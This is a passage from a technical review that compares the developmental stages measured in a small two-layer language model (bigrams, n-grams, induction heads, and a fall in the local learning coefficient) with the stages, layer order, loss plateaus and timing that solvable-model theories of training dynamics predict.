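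One predicted stage, in-context unigrams, has no measured counterpart. Hoogland and colleagues have no score that compares the language model's predictions with the token frequencies in the current input, so nobody knows whether the model passes through this stage. The formulas of Im and colleagues make such a stage plausible, because the value matrices grow before the attention patterns do. For a while, each head would then pass on an average of everything before the current token.

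### Simple strategies before complex ones

The language model progresses from bigrams to n-grams to induction, and solvable models also tend to learn first what depends on the fewest parts. Two further papers find that attention learns late. In one of them, *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), transformers learn artificial languages, and the output layer begins to favour the relevant symbol before the attention layer does. When this order was reversed, with one update to the attention layer followed by training only the output layer until the loss converged, the model did not learn the language correctly.

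*Focus and Dilution* (2026) derives a similar beginning for a model with very small initial weights. The query and key matrices stay about as small as they started, while two other weight matrices quickly take on a rank-one structure. A rank-one matrix cannot hold a table of bigrams, so such a stage would have to end well before LM1 does. It might correspond to the early step in which the larger models studied by Michaelov and colleagues match single-token frequencies.

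The match between the measured and predicted order is weak evidence, because Hoogland and colleagues labelled the stages after finding the boundaries. They already knew from fully trained models of different depths that bigrams, skip-trigrams and induction heads were the likely candidates. Few of the 24 possible orders of the four labels were plausible, because an induction head is of little use without a previous-token head, and n-grams, unlike bigrams, require attention.

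The stage labels have also changed, while the boundaries have stayed the same. *Embryology of a Language Model* describes LM2 as learning multigrams, with or without gaps, instead of common n-grams. Either description fits a theory in which simple patterns come first, so the comparison was unlikely to contradict the theory. The measured order matches the predicted one, but this adds little support for either the predicted stages or the measured ones.

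### Which layer of the induction circuit learns first

Most theories of the induction circuit predict that the second layer learns before the first. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, for example, the second layer's matching of tokens ($\beta$) grows before the first layer's attention to the preceding token ($\alpha$). The language model seems to learn in the opposite order, because the previous-token scores rise in stage LM3 and the prefix-matching scores rise in stage LM4.

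The previous-token score corresponds fairly well to $\alpha$, but the prefix-matching score doesn't measure $\beta$ alone because it depends on both layers. Even with a perfect $\beta$, an induction head cannot attend to the right position until the first layer supplies information about preceding tokens. The second layer may therefore have learned early even though the prefix-matching score rose late.

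The K-composition score is a better substitute for $\beta$. For the two future induction heads, it begins to rise near the start of LM2, before heads 0:1 and 0:4 specialise in the previous token, which is the predicted order. But the score uses a product of first-layer and second-layer matrices, so a change in either layer can raise it. It also measures only how strongly a second-layer head's keys depend on a first-layer head's output, so a high score does not mean the second-layer head matches identical tokens.

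The timing of the previous-token scores fits the predictions less well. If $\alpha$ grows last, the previous-token and prefix-matching scores should rise almost together, because the second layer is ready as soon as the first one is. In the language model, however, the previous-token scores start to rise a whole stage earlier. This is probably because, in natural text, a head that attends to the previous token already helps to predict the n-grams of LM2. The theories leave out this early benefit, since in the solvable tasks such a head is useful mainly as part of the induction circuit.

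The formulas of Im and colleagues do not determine the order of the layers, because their leading terms are the same for every layer. The saved checkpoints could be used to test the order. At each checkpoint, one would measure how strongly head 0:1 attends to the preceding position, and how well the query of head 1:6 for each token matches that same token after it passes through the value and output matrices of head 0:1. The two resulting curves would be close equivalents of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Until someone plots them, the order of the layers is a partial match to the prediction.

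### Plateaus in the loss

In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the loss levels off between stages. The language model's test loss has no clear plateaus, and only the LLC levels off.

In the first version of their study, Hoogland and colleagues hypothesize that milestones are critical points for only part of the data. They contrast this with a standard model in developmental biology, in which every milestone is a critical point of one governing function.

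A simple formula shows how this could work. Let $J$ be a group of predictions that makes up a share $p$ of the total, so that

$$\ell(w)=p\,\ell_J(w)+(1-p)\,\ell_{\text{rest}}(w).$$

Suppose some of the weights, $v$, mainly affect the predictions in $J$. Training can bring $v$ to a point where $\partial\ell_J/\partial v$ is zero while the other weights continue to reduce $\ell_{\text{rest}}$. The total loss then keeps falling even though one part of the model has stopped learning for now. At step 900, $v$ might be the embedding and unembedding matrices, and $J$ might be the predictions that require only the current token.

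The bigram score reaches its minimum at that step, which gives the idea some support. But any quantity that falls and then rises has a minimum along the training path. A critical point must meet a far stronger condition than this, because the gradient with respect to $v$ must be zero in every direction. Nobody has reported this gradient for the language model, although one could compute it from the checkpoints.

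A rival explanation is that the model goes through very many small transitions that blur together in the average. Each pattern could have its own plateau and sudden drop without either being visible in the total. The example with products of two weights shows how soon this happens. Suppose five products have the targets 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and each starts at 0.00000001.

| Target | Product passes 10% of target | Product passes 90% of target | Fall in loss |
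|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 0.500 |
| 1/2 | 15.5 | 19.9 | 0.125 |
| 1/3 | 22.7 | 29.3 | 0.056 |
| 1/4 | 29.7 | 38.5 | 0.031 |
| 1/5 | 36.5 | 47.5 | 0.020 |

The gaps between successive rises shrink from 5.2 to 2.8 to 0.4, and the last two rises overlap. After the first few patterns, the loss no longer plateaus, although every pattern still follows saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Text contains thousands of patterns of gradually decreasing strength.

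Larger initial weights make the rises overlap even sooner. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) points out that saddle-to-saddle results for transformers require assumptions such as diagonal attention matrices and initial weights that approach zero. The language model's position vectors started training with a length of about 0.8, or roughly 0.05 per weight. If the weights in the example also start at 0.05, the rises for the targets 1 and 1/2 already overlap.

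Many small transitions blurring together can explain the smooth loss, but they should smooth the LLC curve as well, because each one would add a small rise. A flat stretch at step 900 would then require a gap in difficulty between the patterns the model learns before and after that step. The small vocabulary could produce such a gap, since it makes the first word pairs the model learns unusually frequent.

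The two explanations are compatible, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the loss could be a sum of terms with different geometries. But the explanations predict different patterns in the losses of individual tokens. If many word pairs stop improving at about step 900, a large part of the model has reached a common milestone, but if they stop at widely scattered times, the boundary needs another explanation.

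How sharp a transition looks also depends on what one measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect was a sharp transition in the whole model. By contrast, the two induction heads in the language model form several thousand steps apart, so their combined effect would be spread out even if each head formed abruptly.

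For the loss as a whole, the verdict is a mismatch. Whether the predicted plateaus exist for parts of the data is untested.

### The fall in the LLC during LM3

The fall in the LLC during LM3 conflicts with both the standard Bayesian picture and saddle-to-saddle theory, in which deep linear networks learn increasingly complex approximations of their data. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the fall is an open problem.

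Their first version did include a second type of Bayesian transition, called type B, in which the loss stays about the same and the LLC falls. They assigned LM3 to this type. The free energy formula permits such a transition only if its smaller terms, which include the effect of the prior, favour the earlier solution at first. If $\Delta c$ is this initial advantage, the later solution takes over when

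$$n\,\Delta\ell+\Delta\lambda\,\ln n=\Delta c,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ and $\Delta\lambda$ are the falls in the loss and the LLC.

The model has seen 650,000 sequences by the start of LM3. With equal losses and an LLC fall of 1.57, the earlier solution would need an advantage of 21 to delay the transition until then. The measured loss falls by 0.18 nats, which raises the required advantage to about 117,000, so LM3 is a poor example of type B. That advantage is not quite absurd, since it is only 0.035 for each of the model's 3.4 million weights. A prior that penalises large weights could supply it if the later solution needed larger weights, but nobody has shown that it does. The calculation also treats the optimiser as if it were Bayesian.

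Networks that grok also become simpler, and *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested whether this compression causes generalisation or results from it. Compression started after test accuracy rose in all 45 runs of one architecture and for 28 of 29 random seeds of another. Forcing the weights to have low rank did not speed up grokking.

In-context learning appears only in LM4, so if the fall in LM3 prepared the model for it, the order would be the reverse of that in the grokking results. The fall fits those results better as a consequence of LM2, since some first-layer heads later lose simple patterns they learned in that stage. The regression transformer follows the same sequence, learning in context in LR2 before its LLC falls in LR3 and LR4. This is still only a resemblance, and no theory derives the fall from the training process.

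The LLC therefore changes in the predicted direction in the stages where it rises but not in LM3, provided that the fall measured there is not an estimator error. The mismatch is more informative than the matches because almost any account of learning predicts that a model becomes more complex as it improves. A theory that also predicted when a model becomes simpler would gain much more support from the data.

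### Timing

No theory predicts a boundary at step 900, 6,500 or 8,500, or the ratios between these steps, which are about 1 to 7 to 9. The theories that cover timing describe how it changes with some property of the model or the data, but they don't give the constants needed to convert this into a number of training steps.

For example, the first stage in *Focus and Dilution* lasts for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the initial weights. Each tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ should therefore lengthen the stage by the same amount. Training the language model with several values of $\varepsilon$ would show whether the boundary at step 900 moves this way.

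Lavie and colleagues come closest to giving an absolute number. Their threshold of about 300 training sequences can be scaled up to the language model's 5,000-token vocabulary and context length of 1,024, keeping the noise and the prior fixed. This gives between 46,000 and 750,000 sequences, depending on the relative size of two constants in the prior. At 100 new sequences per step, that is steps 460 to 7,500. The range includes the start of LM3 at step 6,500, but it is far too wide to count as a prediction. The theory also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas the language model is trained on each sequence only once.

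The effect of context length allows a firmer comparison. In the theories of Muşat and colleagues and of Gibson and colleagues, the induction circuit takes longer to form when the input is longer. Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite on natural text. Their fitted rule implies that when the context length doubles, induction heads emerge after 35% fewer training steps, though after 30% more tokens.

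The reason is probably that a longer text contains more repeated phrases and gives the optimiser more predictions to learn from at each step. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the number of steps depends on the number of tokens per update. In their rule, doubling the batch size also reduces the number of steps by 23%. Theories that use the exact gradient over all possible data cannot reproduce this effect of batch size, because they have no batches.

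The fitted rule does not explain the language model's timing either. Even for a batch of one sequence, it gives about 7,800 steps, still earlier than the start of LM4 at step 8,500. Batch size therefore cannot account for the delay, and the much smaller vocabulary is a more likely cause. No theory has yet been tested against the boundary steps themselves. The predicted effect of context length does not match natural text, at least for these two theories.

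### One rule for both kinds of model

All these comparisons match a boundary found by one method with a stage found by another. A better test would apply the same stage-detection rule to a solvable attention model and to a language model. A literature search in December 2026 found no study that does this.

The closest study is *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which uses influence functions to estimate how much a training example affects a particular prediction. It derives how influence changes in a solvable model that learns a hierarchy of features one level at a time. When the model moves to a new level, an example's influence can peak sharply or change sign, and experiments confirm this. In language models, the influence of tokens such as delimiters and induction patterns also changes suddenly. But the solvable model is not an attention model. The study also compares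 these changes in language models with transitions researchers already knew about, so it does not test whether influence alone can locate the boundaries.

The missing study could use the Markov-chain task. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* also uses transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks, and long plateaus in the loss make it fairly clear where their stages end. One could estimate the LLC at their checkpoints and apply the detection rule with the same smoothing and tolerance that Hoogland and colleagues used for the language model. If the rule missed the switch from in-context unigrams to in-context bigrams, or placed boundaries where the transformers' predictions did not change, we would have much less reason to trust the boundaries it finds in the language model.
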